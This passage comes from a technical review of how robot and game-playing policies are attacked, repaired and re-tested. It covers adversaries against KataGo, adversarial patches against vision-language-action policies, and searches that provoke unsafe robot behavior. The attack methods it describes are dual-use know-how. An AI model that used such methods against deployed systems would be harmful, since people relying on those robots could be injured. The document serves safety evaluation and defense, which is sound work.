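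KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues found that the repaired program never lost to the original adversary. They then trained that adversary further against a repaired version from December 2023, and the adversary won 65% of games with a slightly different ring. Another adversary won 91% of games in a new way, by leading KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, a further adversary could beat the updated program in 56% of games, again with a ring, even when the program searched very deeply before each move.

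The researchers also made their own repairs over nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender. The defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained against, and it still beat the earlier ones.

To test the final defender, the researchers trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. The adversary's win rate depended on how many positions the defender examined before each move, which Go programmers count in "visits". About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

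| Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |

The new adversary needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender. It also used a ring, but an elongated one. Human players find all these rings about equally easy to deal with, but the defender had not learned to deal with rings in general from nine rounds of examples. This is the clearest case of a repair leaving similar failures, because the remaining failures had the same cause as the repaired ones.

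The same table contains evidence that the repairs helped. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the unrepaired program, while the fresh one won only 4% against the repaired program. But that 4% was partly due to the fresh adversary's weakness. The adversary from the ninth round, which had used about a quarter as much computation as the defender, still won 42% of games at a much deeper level of search. A developer who tested only with the fresh adversary at 4,096 visits would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

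Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because learning to resist each one took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of producing varied attacks would help more than additional practice against the same ones. A program with a different type of neural network was also vulnerable to rings.

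A Go opponent may play any legal move, so every successful attack is a fair test, whereas many attacks on a scratching robot involve movements that no user would make. The robot therefore has to withstand a smaller set of attacks. But designers of robots that touch people lack the simple rules and perfect simulator available for Go.

### A walking controller that withstood re-attack

The best counter-evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who also attacked a much more advanced controller for the same four-legged robot. This controller senses the terrain, remembers recent movements and rarely falls in practice. The winning team in an American underground robotics competition had used it.

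The adversary could change the controller's commands by up to half a metre per second, add up to three degrees of error to its estimate of the body's tilt, and push on the robot's feet with up to 15 newtons. Even without the pushes, the adversary made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. An adversary limited to two degrees of tilt error could not do this.

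The researchers then fine-tuned the controller in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary in 5% of trials. They kept this share low because too many attacks can make a robot overly cautious. New adversaries failed to topple the repaired robot, even when the researchers allowed five degrees of error in the tilt estimate. The real robot also withstood the new attacks while an operator disturbed it further. The repair barely changed how accurately the robot followed commands.

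The five-degree limit is wider than the three degrees in the first attack, so the repair extended beyond the conditions that the controller had practised. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning on known failures can generalize, but only for errors of up to five degrees. The researchers chose that limit as realistic on expert advice, and they had measured errors of almost three degrees on a flat indoor floor. They add that errors tend to grow significantly on uneven or slippery ground and when something disturbs the robot. A slip on a wet slope could therefore push the error past the tested limit when the robot most needs an accurate estimate.

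An adversary's success depends on which channels it can attack as well as how large its changes can be. Before the repair, attacks within the original limits failed when they targeted only the commands, the tilt estimate or the feet, but succeeded when they targeted any two together. An adversary that fails may therefore succeed once it can use another channel. The researchers did not attack the controller's 208 measurements of terrain height, which they think are probably vulnerable, and they say their method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

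An attack can also fail because it needs too much computing power. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a vision system that moves to see a scene from several viewpoints, which helps it resist misleading patterns. Using one graphics card, its designers could attack the whole system over four movements, but not over the full 16. The system might be robust over 16 movements, or an attack with more computing power might succeed.

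In another experiment, Shi and colleagues measured how much force three controllers could withstand. The first was trained without random disturbances, the second was trained with them, and the third was a version of the second that was also fine-tuned on attacks. The researchers trained a separate adversary against each controller, then reduced the force the adversary could use until the robot withstood it. The fine-tuned robot tolerated the strongest pushes. Developers can use this kind of threshold to compare repairs even when a strong enough adversary defeats all of them.

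It is unclear why the advanced controller's repair generalized while the simple one's did not extend to the other side. The advanced controller had more varied initial training and better sensors, and its first adversary had no forbidden direction. No experiment tested these explanations separately.

### New attacks on policies that use cameras

The most informative recent re-attack concerns robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, attacked such policies with patches, which are patterns that disrupt the network when they appear in a camera's view. They repaired the part of the network that processes images by training it on patched views. Then they computed new patches against the repaired policy, with the same amount of computation as before. The table shows success rates on two sets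 of ten simulated tasks, with 500 trials per figure and patches on both cameras:

| Test | Goal tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no patches | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Original policy, original patches | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Repaired policy, original patches | 96.2% | 85.2% |
| Repaired policy, new patches | 85.4% | 43.8% |

By these figures, $G$ is 0.85 for the Goal tasks and 0.45 for the Long tasks, so the same repair method kept most of its benefit on the Goal tasks but lost more than half of it on the Long tasks. Little of this difference was visible in the test with the original patches, where the repaired policy for the Long tasks did only 11 percentage points worse than the one for the Goal tasks. With new patches, the gap grew to almost 42 points.

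A different kind of attack can be even harder to defend against. On an older policy, the same repair method raised success on the Goal tasks from zero to 60.4% against the patches used in training, but only to 2.8% against an attack designed to misdirect the network's attention. Another repair method reached 74.6% and 73.0% against the two attacks, respectively. That method and the attention attack come from the same earlier work, so the method may have been designed with that attack in mind. Even so, its success against both attacks means that the narrow protection was specific to the first method and is not true of repairs in general.

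Some repairs also transfer to other tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues computed how a repair had changed a network trained on one set of tasks, then added the same change to networks trained on others. Combining the changes from two such repairs gave 81.2% success on the Goal tasks and 46.6% on the Long tasks against new patches, about as good as repairs made for those tasks. With a real robot arm and printed patches, this approach raised average success from 20.3% to 45.8%. A repair that transfers well to new tasks can still fail against a new attack, so developers have to test new tasks and new attacks separately.

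The strength of the attacks used during repair also matters. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies fine-tuned against disturbances of one fixed strength became robust mainly to that strength, and the protection did not carry over well to much stronger or even much weaker attacks. Policies fine-tuned against randomly varied strengths were robust over a wider range. This is a reason to train a scratching robot on arm jerks of many sizes, since training only on the most violent one may not protect against gentler ones.

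### Repairs tested on the cases they trained on

Many repairs have had less demanding tests. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. The method selects points on the object's surface, moves them to produce many altered shapes, and runs the robot with each shape in simulation. It then makes further variations of the shapes that caused the most failures. For example, a plug whose body differs slightly from the original can rotate in the robot's gripper when it touches the socket.

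The researchers fine-tuned plug-insertion policies on some of these difficult shapes together with the original plug. The first two rows below are separate repairs of the same policy, each with one difficult shape. The third is a repair of a policy that also uses a three-dimensional scan of the plug, and it trained on five difficult shapes at once:

| Training shapes, besides the original | Difficult shapes, before | Difficult shapes, after | Original plug, before | Original plug, after |
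|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| Shape 2 | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Five other shapes | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |

These gains were up to about 60 percentage points, and they carried over to a real robot. In 40 trials with a printed copy of shape 1, success rose from 22.5% to 90%. With shape 2, it rose from 55% to 82.5%. The improvement shows that many of the original failures were avoidable.

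In simulation, the repair on shape 1 reduced performance on the original plug by 8.5 percentage points, although Goel and colleagues conclude that the repairs preserved it. In the real trials, success with that plug fell from 90% to 85% after the same repair, a difference of only two trials in 40. The simulated drop is a possible regression that deserves a larger test.

Each repaired policy was tested only on the shapes used in its repair and on the original plug, so the results do not show how far the repairs generalize. A first check would be to test the policy repaired on shape 1 with shape 2, and vice versa. A stronger test would be to run the shape search again on each repaired policy. If the search quickly found a new plug that reduced success to 25%, the repair would have shifted the failure to a different shape rather than removed it.

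Repair methods that compute all their attacks in advance can also miss weaknesses that the policy develops during training. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to find changes to a robot's actions that hurt the original policy's performance. It then applies these changes in a random share of trials during fine-tuning. Running the search only once saves a great deal of computation, but the attacks still target the original policy's weaknesses after fine-tuning has changed the policy.

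Zhang, Cao and colleagues train the adversary and the humanoid in alternation to keep the adversary up to date. The adversary can interfere with the robot's sensors, actions and motors, but it is penalized for each step at which it interferes. It therefore learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable, such as when it moves from flat ground to stairs. Under these learned attacks, policies without adversarial training never succeeded, while the adversarially trained policy succeeded in 95.7% of trials.

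This alternation resembles many small rounds of re-attack, but with the same adversary throughout. The researchers do not specify whether they trained a fresh adversary for the final test. If they reused the one from training, the 95.7% describes performance against an adversary the policy had already faced.

They also tested the real robot on terrain that no adversary had designed, with 20 attempts on each type:

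| Terrain | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The adversarially trained robot did better on all five surfaces, which is good evidence that it learned something more general than how to resist one opponent. The result is weaker evidence about rare failures, because 20 ordinary attempts on a slope would probably not include the worst possible slip.

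### Repeated rounds of corrective data

Developers can also repair a policy by showing it how to recover from its own mistakes. *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language-model agent. The agent groups a sample of failed attempts at household tasks by cause. For each group, it writes one program to detect the failure and another to recover from it. The recovery programs then produce demonstrations for training the robot policy, starting from both the original failures and slightly altered copies. After each update, the agent repeats the process on the new policy's failures.

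Two rounds raised average success on three collections of simulated tasks:

| Task collection | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| RoboTwin | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 79% | 88% | 91% |

The test trials were separate from those that supplied the failures, so the gains go beyond the repaired cases. But the gains were measured in ordinary trials, with no adversary searching for remaining weaknesses. The second round was a new inspection of the policy, not another attack on it.

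That inspection showed how much one repair had changed the failures. The first detection programs had assigned at least 94% of the original policy's failures to the right cause, but only 54% to 72% of the updated policy's failures, depending on the task collection. After the agent revised the programs, the figure rose to at least 93%. A fixed list of known failures therefore becomes outdated after a single repair, and a developer who keeps testing against it will see improvement while missing much of what still goes wrong.

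Some failures that first appear after training probably existed before it. In a meat-canning task, the original policy rarely got the jar out of the cabinet. After it improved at this, it more often reached the later steps of opening the jar and fetching the sausage, and failed there instead. The original policy would presumably have failed at these steps too if it had reached them, so these failures are not regressions. A developer can check this by starting the original policy from the later step.

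Qi and colleagues also compared ways of building a repair on a task where the robot picks up trash. The original policy succeeded in 42.5% of 40 trials. Success fell to 20% when separate agents wrote a recovery for each failure, and rose to 50% when all failures with the same cause shared one recovery program. Adding altered copies of the failures raised it to 58%. The amount of training data was about the same in each case.

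The researchers attribute the drop to inconsistent demonstrations. A robot with many joints can recover from the same mistake in many ways, and separate agents chose different ones, which left the policy with no clear pattern to learn. The comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that a repair generalizes better if it teaches one response to a whole group of failures. For the scratching robot, a developer might teach it to withdraw the tool and approach again after a sudden arm movement in any direction. Re-attacking the policy with new jerks, shrugs and twists would show whether the group was broad enough.

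## How residual failures are searched for and inspected

Attacking a repaired robot again can reveal that it still fails. To decide what to do about the failure, a developer also needs to know how often it will occur in use and how much harm it could do, which a single success rate doesn't show separately.

Suppose two scratching robots each succeed in 99% of 10,000 trials (made-up numbers). Robot A misses the itch in the other 100 trials. Robot B misses it in 90 and strikes the person's head in 10. If failures of kind $k$ occur with probability $p_k$ and each does harm $h_k$, the expected harm per trial is

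$$H = \sum_k p_k h_k$$

If a missed itch counts as 1 unit of harm and a blow to the head as 1,000, robot A does 0.01 units of harm per trial and robot B does about 1.01, roughly 100 times as much, although their success rates are the same. These totals leave out any kind of failure that nobody has found.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) divides testing into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the probability can accomplish all three, because the calculation also finds individual failures and identifies the most likely one. None of these tasks measures harm, but a developer can account for harm by estimating a separate probability for each kind of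 failure, such as contact with the head above a certain force.

### Random sampling

In the simplest search, developers sample simulated people and surroundings at random, in the proportions they expect in use, and test the robot with each sample. The share of failed trials directly estimates how often the robot will fail in use, if those proportions are right.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If a robot fails once in 10,000 trials on average, a test of 10,000 trials has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about a million trials. A test without failures still limits how high the rate can plausibly be, but it gives the developer nothing to inspect or repair.

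### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a learned search to find the most likely path to a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the near-collisions they found to the system's developers.

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a movement by another aircraft. The simulator advances one step and returns the probability of that disturbance in the current state $s_t$. It also reports whether a failure has occurred and, if the trial ends without one, how close it came. The agent's reward is

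$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the trial ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is zero or a positive constant, and $d$ is the miss distance, which lets the agent measure whether it is getting closer to a failure before it has caused one. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to failure earns the most reward of any path that ends in failure. Suppose that either one violent jerk, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or two small jerks, with a probability of 1 in 50 each, would make the scratching robot spin. The two small jerks have a combined probability of 1 in 2,500, so the agent should settle on them.

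Without the probabilities of disturbances, adaptive stress testing would often return failures that no system could avoid. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. The frontier search of He and colleagues addresses this problem by penalizing motions unlike those of a reference partner. Adaptive stress testing instead needs an actual probability for each disturbance, which is hard to obtain for future users' movements.

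The method can test software whose inner workings are hidden, as long as the tester can set the simulator's random seeds. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly. Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the agent for failures that occurred in only one of them. A developer could use this version to search directly for regressions by comparing a retrained robot with its predecessor.

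The standard reward treats all failures alike, so a light touch counts as much as a hard collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changed the reward to reflect severity as well as likelihood. Such searches also tend to converge on a single failure, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes and the attacks on the four-legged robot showed.

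A search may not return the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by the tree search used in earlier work.

### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search keeps the worst case of each kind, not just the worst case overall. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used it to test a robot arm that helps a user grasp a bottle. The user steers the arm with a joystick. The robot infers from the steering which bottle the user wants and adds its own movement towards it.

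The researchers chose two measures on which the cases should differ: the distance between the bottles, and how far the user's steering strays from a straight path. They divided the range of the first into 25 intervals and of the second into 100, which gave a grid of 2,500 cells. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, fills the grid as follows:

1. Generate 100 random cases, simulate them, and put each in the cell that matches its two measurements.
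2. Pick a stored case at random and slightly change the bottles' positions and the user's steering.
3. Simulate the new case and find its cell.
4. Store the new case if the cell is empty, or if the robot took longer than in the case already there.
5. Return to step 2 until the search has simulated 10,000 cases.

The search took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor. MAP-Elites filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for an optimizer that looked only for the worst case. When the researchers replaced the steering measure with an estimate of how rational the user's steering was, MAP-Elites again filled 63%, compared with 22% for random sampling and 25% for the optimizer.

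Random sampling left gaps because random inputs do not produce evenly spread cases. A user steers almost perfectly only if five random deviations are all small, so random sampling produced few such users. MAP-Elites could reach them gradually by making small changes to cases it had already stored.

The grid does not show how often the robot will fail. Half the cells could contain failures and still represent only one user in a thousand. Each cell also keeps only one case, so a collision can be replaced by a case with similar measurements in which the robot took longer. Developers who care about collisions should score them directly. He et al. suggest using quality-diversity methods to speed up their own search for natural motions that make a robot fail.

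### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure will occur by making the dangerous conditions common in the test and then correcting for it. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in use and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The developer draws $N$ cases from $q$ and computes

$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i) \, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

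where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the robot fails in case $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The ratio $p/q$ reduces the weight of failures under conditions that the test made more common.

Suppose the user jerks an arm violently in 0.1% of real trials, and the robot fails in 20% of those trials and in no others. The true failure rate is then 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A random test of 1,000 trials would contain no failure 82% of the time. If the developer instead includes a violent jerk in half of the 1,000 trials, about 100 trials will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

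$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0002$$

This matches the true rate, and its standard error is about 10%. Random sampling would need about 555,000 trials to be equally precise.

The correction can also make the estimate unstable. A trial without a violent jerk has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If the robot failed in one such trial, the estimate would rise by 0.002, ten times the original figure. A test that rarely includes a dangerous condition will therefore usually underestimate how much that condition contributes to the failure rate, and occasionally overestimate it greatly. If $q$ is zero for that condition, failures under it never enter the estimate.

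The estimate also depends on $p$, the fraction of trials in which real users jerk violently, which cannot be checked in simulation. If $p$ is 1% instead of 0.1%, the true failure rate is 1 in 500.

### Inspecting one failure

A search returns a recorded case, and the developer still has to work out what went wrong. In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's most surprising result, one bottle stood close behind another, and the robot stopped at the front one even though the user steered almost perfectly towards the back one. The robot used a hand-designed algorithm with no robustness training, so this was not a residual failure, but a developer would inspect a residual failure in the same way.

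The researchers reran cases from different parts of the grid to check that the robot, not a simulator fault, had caused the failures. They also reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a person at the joystick. If the robot or simulator behaves randomly, each case needs many replays, because a failure in one run of 50 calls for a different response from a failure in every run.

One way to inspect a failure is to check whether a better policy could have avoided it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed one part of the robot's cost function, and the robot then reached the correct bottle. This proves that a better policy existed for this case, but not that the altered robot is better overall, since the removed part helps the user line up the gripper with a bottle.

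Inspecting a failure includes judging whether a person would act as the simulated user did. Two bottles in a line are common on a table, and most people would steer straight towards one of them. The simulated user's next actions are less realistic. It pushed the joystick more gently as the arm neared each point on its path, even when the robot was stuck, whereas real users in pilot studies pushed harder when they wanted to correct the robot. The researchers confirmed that a full push would free the arm, so a real user could still reach the bottle, but only by pushing hard to correct the robot. This may be a serious obstacle for a user with weak hands, though only a small nuisance for someone with strong ones.

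Inspecting a failure involves finding the first wrong action, which here comes before the visible failure, the arm stopping. The robot's cost function for reaching a bottle is constant at a distance and falls once the gripper is near. When the gripper approaches the front bottle on its way to the other one, the front bottle's cost drops, and the robot's estimate that the user wants that bottle rises to near certainty. The robot then commands motion towards the front bottle, which cancels the user's weaker command and stops the arm.

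A developer can investigate a trained policy's failure by rerunning it from saved states, even though the network has no readable cost function. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved the simulator's state every 20 steps of a run in which a policy failed to stack one bowl on another, then restarted the policy from each state. The policy completed the task from the first two states but not from the later ones, so its decisive mistake probably came soon after the second.

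To find how far a failure extends, a developer could slide the rear bottle sideways a centimetre at a time until the robot succeeds, then repeat this with different gaps between the bottles. A failure that disappears after a few millimetres matters much less than one that covers half the table. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not measure this region, but they suggested a new search with the bottles' alignment as one of the measures. Their original grid did not include alignment, and the search found the failure only because aligned bottles can also be close together.

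The robot also stopped at the wrong bottle when the user's steering was very erratic. The two cases look different, but they belong in the same group because the same change to the cost function fixed both. A collision caused by another algorithm, which blends the user's and the robot's commands, belongs in a separate group. The user steered around one side of an obstacle and the robot around the other, so the blended command drove the arm into it. A stall and a collision can both happen even when the user steers almost perfectly, but the collision is likely to do more harm.

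### Searching for physically unsafe behavior

Recent tests apply these ideas to general-purpose robot policies. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous behavior in six such policies by adding a single object, such as a knife, to ordinary scenes from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

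The search first records where the robot's hand travels, grasps and oscillates in the unaltered scene. It places the object in one of these regions and uses a stand-in policy to check that the unsafe behavior can occur. It then runs the policy under test. If nothing unsafe happens, it moves the object about a centimetre towards the point where the hand came closest, or where the gripper closed, and tries again. The search stops at the first unsafe event or after ten rounds.

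The violations include single events, repeated events such as several knocks, and sequences in which one event makes a later one dangerous. They fall into four categories, none of which covers direct injury to a person: damage to property, misuse of a dangerous item, damage to the robot, and harm to the surroundings.

The table compares how often the search succeeded with how often a single new run in the finished scenes was unsafe:

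| Policy | Search triggered the violation | Single run in the finished scenes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 69.5% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 59.3% |

The search results are strong evidence that the failures exist, but they overstate how often a given scene is dangerous, because each search allowed up to ten attempts. For π0.5, 57.0% of single runs in the initial scenes were unsafe before the search adjusted the object, so much of the 95.5% for π0.5 probably comes from repeated attempts. Neither column measures how often users will leave a knife in these places.

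In most of the unsafe runs, the robot completed its task or at least handled one of the right objects, so an ordinary success rate would count some of these runs as successes. The search also tended to trigger violations more often in more capable policies, because a robot that reliably reaches its target will also reliably reach a knife lying on top of it. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 76.5% for OpenVLA, but the search triggered violations in it far more often.

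Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the tasks remain possible because their method moves only the added object. In one group of scenes, however, none of the six policies completed the task, so those runs do not confirm that it was possible. The unsafe behavior was probably still avoidable, since a robot that stood still would not have picked up the knife. In tests on a real Franka arm, the researchers put a knife on the target object or cups in the robot's path. They ran ten trials per task, and more than 80% of trials were unsafe.

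A monitor trained on the unsafe runs stops the robot when it predicts danger. On tasks included in its training, the monitor reduced the share of unsafe runs from 90.9% to 31.4%. On two tasks it had not seen, it reduced the share from 98.3% to 46.7%, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 10 percentage points. A new search for attacks against the monitored robot would show how much of this protection remains.

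### Changing the scene during a task

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, measured how often policies fail when something changes after the robot has started to move. Their benchmark has 8,000 cases, each of which runs twice from the same starting state. In one run nothing changes. In the other, the robot repeats exactly the same actions until its hand nears the object, and then the simulator makes one change. There are 1,000 cases for each of eight changes:

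- the target object moves
- the destination moves
- the camera shifts
- the lighting changes
- the camera images become noisy
- the scene's colours change
- five irrelevant objects appear
- an obstacle appears near the target

The pairing lets the researchers separate failures linked to the change from those that would have happened anyway. All 14 policies did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target caused the largest loss for 11 of them.

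The average loss can also be misleading here. SmolVLA's success rate fell by only 11.0 points, the smallest drop of any policy, but it had succeeded in just 26.1% of the unchanged runs and failed in more than half of those cases after the change. MolmoAct2's success rate fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. It failed 1,336 cases that it had solved without the change and solved 264 that it had previously failed.

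In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the size of the camera shift and found that less extreme shifts also increased failures. A policy called X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of cases without a shift, 51.7% with a quarter of the original shift, 29.1% with half of it and 12.4% with the full shift.

Three policies were also tested with the camera shifted from the start. In 84 cases, a policy succeeded with both the original and the shifted view but failed when the camera moved halfway through. The task was still possible from the new view, so these failures were probably avoidable, although some may have been due to chance.

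Before testing any policy, Zhang, Jin and colleagues used automated checks to confirm that moved objects had support, stayed within reach and did not collide with anything. These checks do not show that the changes look natural to people or that the task can still be completed, and the researchers' human review of feasibility is incomplete. Some changes happen abruptly in the simulator, whereas in a home the robot would usually see someone move a cup. The eight kinds of change also make up equal shares of the benchmark, but they may not be equally common in use. The researchers did not record dangerous contacts, so the results do not measure harm.

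### Starting from the robot's own mistakes

*LIBERO-Recover* takes its cases from mistakes that policies made by themselves. Liu and colleagues ran several policies on 130 LIBERO tasks and used a vision-language model to find the moment in each video when the task first visibly went wrong, with human reviewers checking its output. They restored the simulator to the resulting state and tested whether a policy could still finish the task. The benchmark contains 2,178 such cases in four levels of difficulty. For OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest of the six policies they tested, the recovery rates across four collections of tasks were:

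| What recovery requires | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Repeating the failed action | 39–57% |
| Adapting the action to a slightly changed object | 12–42% |
| Restoring an object before continuing | 9–25% |
| Clearing or restoring something else in the scene | 0–9% |

The same policy succeeded in about 97% of ordinary LIBERO trials, but that score doesn't show how poorly it copes once something has gone wrong. In one typical failure, a robot missed a bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate as though it were holding the bowl. A robot that checked its grasp could have tried again. A scratching robot with the same weakness might keep scratching after the person had moved their arm away.

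One possible repair is to have the robot look at the scene more often. General-purpose policies usually plan a short series of movements and carry them out before looking again. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies recovered less often as this series grew from 4 movements to 32. In *LIBERO-MAX*, however, X-VLA's success after a change rose from 10.8% to 39.2% as the series grew from 2 movements to 16. X-VLA also did much worse with short series when nothing changed, so the best length probably depends on the policy. A developer who inspected only a few failures could easily choose the wrong repair.

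Liu and colleagues also tried training on recoveries. Human operators demonstrated 3,184 recoveries from 413 failures, which the researchers kept out of the test. Training two policies on these demonstrations together with the original data had little effect:

| Policy | Recovery, before | Recovery, after | Ordinary tasks, before | Ordinary tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
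| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

The recovery rates are averages over the four collections of tasks. For OpenVLA-OFT, Liu and colleagues report a starting rate of 20.8%, which does not match their results for the separate collections. After training for this kind of situation, both policies still failed to recover in about three quarters of cases or more. The operators' demonstrations make it likely that many of these failures were avoidable, although they did not demonstrate a recovery from every test case.

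## Whether population coverage can support a claim of physical safety

A developer who has repaired the failures a search found will want to claim that the robot is physically safe. No test can show that a robot will never hurt anyone, so the claim has to mean that harmful failures happen less often in real use than a stated limit. For the scratching robot, the limit might be one hard blow or scrape per user per year.

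The argument from the training population to this claim has four premises:

1. The policy does well with every member of the population.
2. The population covers actual use.
3. The policy behaves similarly with people who fall between members.
4. The simulator is faithful to real robots and real people.

None of these will hold exactly, so each needs a margin of error. Let $a$ be the highest rate of harmful failures with any member in simulation. Let $b$ be the most that this rate can rise between a member and a person within distance $r$ of that member, and $s$ the most by which the real rate can exceed the simulated one. Finally, let $u$ be the share of real use that lies farther than $r$ from every member, which is $1 - C_r$ in the earlier notation. The rate of harmful failures in real use is then at most

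$$(1-u)(a + b + s) + u \;\le\; a + b + s + u$$

The uncovered share counts in full because the population provides no information about what the robot does there, so the bound has to allow for the robot always failing there. With made-up values of 0.0001 for $a$, 0.0002 for $b$, 0.0005 for $s$ and 0.01 for $u$, the bound is about 1.1%. Someone who uses the robot 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, could then experience as many as 79 harmful failures a year on average. To guarantee an average of no more than one a year, the four terms would have to add up to at most 1 in 7,300.

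### Good results with every member

A policy often performs poorly with part of the population it trained with. An average score can hide poor results for one group, and the Half-Cheetah policy trained with randomization scored poorly over its own training range. The score may also leave out harm, as the success rule for the scratching task does.

Developers can answer this objection more fully than any other objection, because they can test the simulated members as much as they like. They can test each member separately, record the force of every contact, and refuse to release a policy that exceeds the limit with any of them.

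At the simulation speed that Hinckeldey and colleagues reached, simulating 74,000 trials of 100 steps with each of 80 members would take only about five hours in total. If no trial produced a harmful contact, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000 with every one of the 80 members. That would settle $a$ but not the other three terms.

### Coverage of actual use

Testing a policy with a population cannot show whether the population is complete, because anything missing from the population is also missing from the test. Whoever lists the factors may think of tremor and weakness but not of hiccups, a cat on the lap or a loose sleeve that catches the tool.

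The way people use the robot also changes after release. Someone who has relied on it for six months may stop watching the arm, lean closer to it, or try to get it to scratch their neck. A population built before release may not include any of these behaviors.

A developer can reply that the training population doesn't need to cover everyone. Regulators approve some medicines only for adults, and a developer could likewise sell the robot only to people whose range of movement lies within the range the population covers. Recordings of supervised use could then test the coverage. If 300 sessions with randomly chosen users all lay within distance $r$ of some member of the training population, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sessions were uncovered.

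This is a good way to find large gaps, but 1% is still far too high to meet a limit of one harmful failure a year. Reducing $u$ alone to 1 in 7,300 would take about 21,900 such sessions. The recordings also reveal only differences that the distance measures. If the distance compares only joint angles, a session with wet, slippery skin will look covered.

### Similar behavior between members

During physical contact, a small difference in a person's position can lead to a large difference in outcome. If the person's arm is a centimetre lower than usual, the tool may pass over it, and a robot that waits for a force reading may keep pushing until it reaches the ribs. A Go program learned to handle many rings of stones and then lost to an elongated one, which shows that a network may treat two cases very differently even when people find them alike.

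Suppose the scratching robot fails only when the arm jerks by 11 to 14 degrees. A developer who tests jerks of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees will see five successes and may conclude that every jerk in between is safe.

Defenders of coverage can reply that most responses change gradually, and that a developer could test at intervals of one degree, which would expose this failure. Such closely spaced tests are practical for two or three features, but with ten features, halving the spacing in every direction multiplies the number of cases by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The developer can use an adversary to search the gaps, but an unsuccessful search doesn't put an upper limit on $b$.

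### A faithful simulator

Simulated people do not feel pain, but a real person who feels a scrape may tense up, pull away or grab the tool, which can turn a light contact into a hard one. Reinforcement learning also strengthens any movement that earns reward in the simulator, including movements that work only because the simulator is wrong. In *GenPHRI*, arm movements that did not affect the scratching robot in simulation made it miss more often with real participants.

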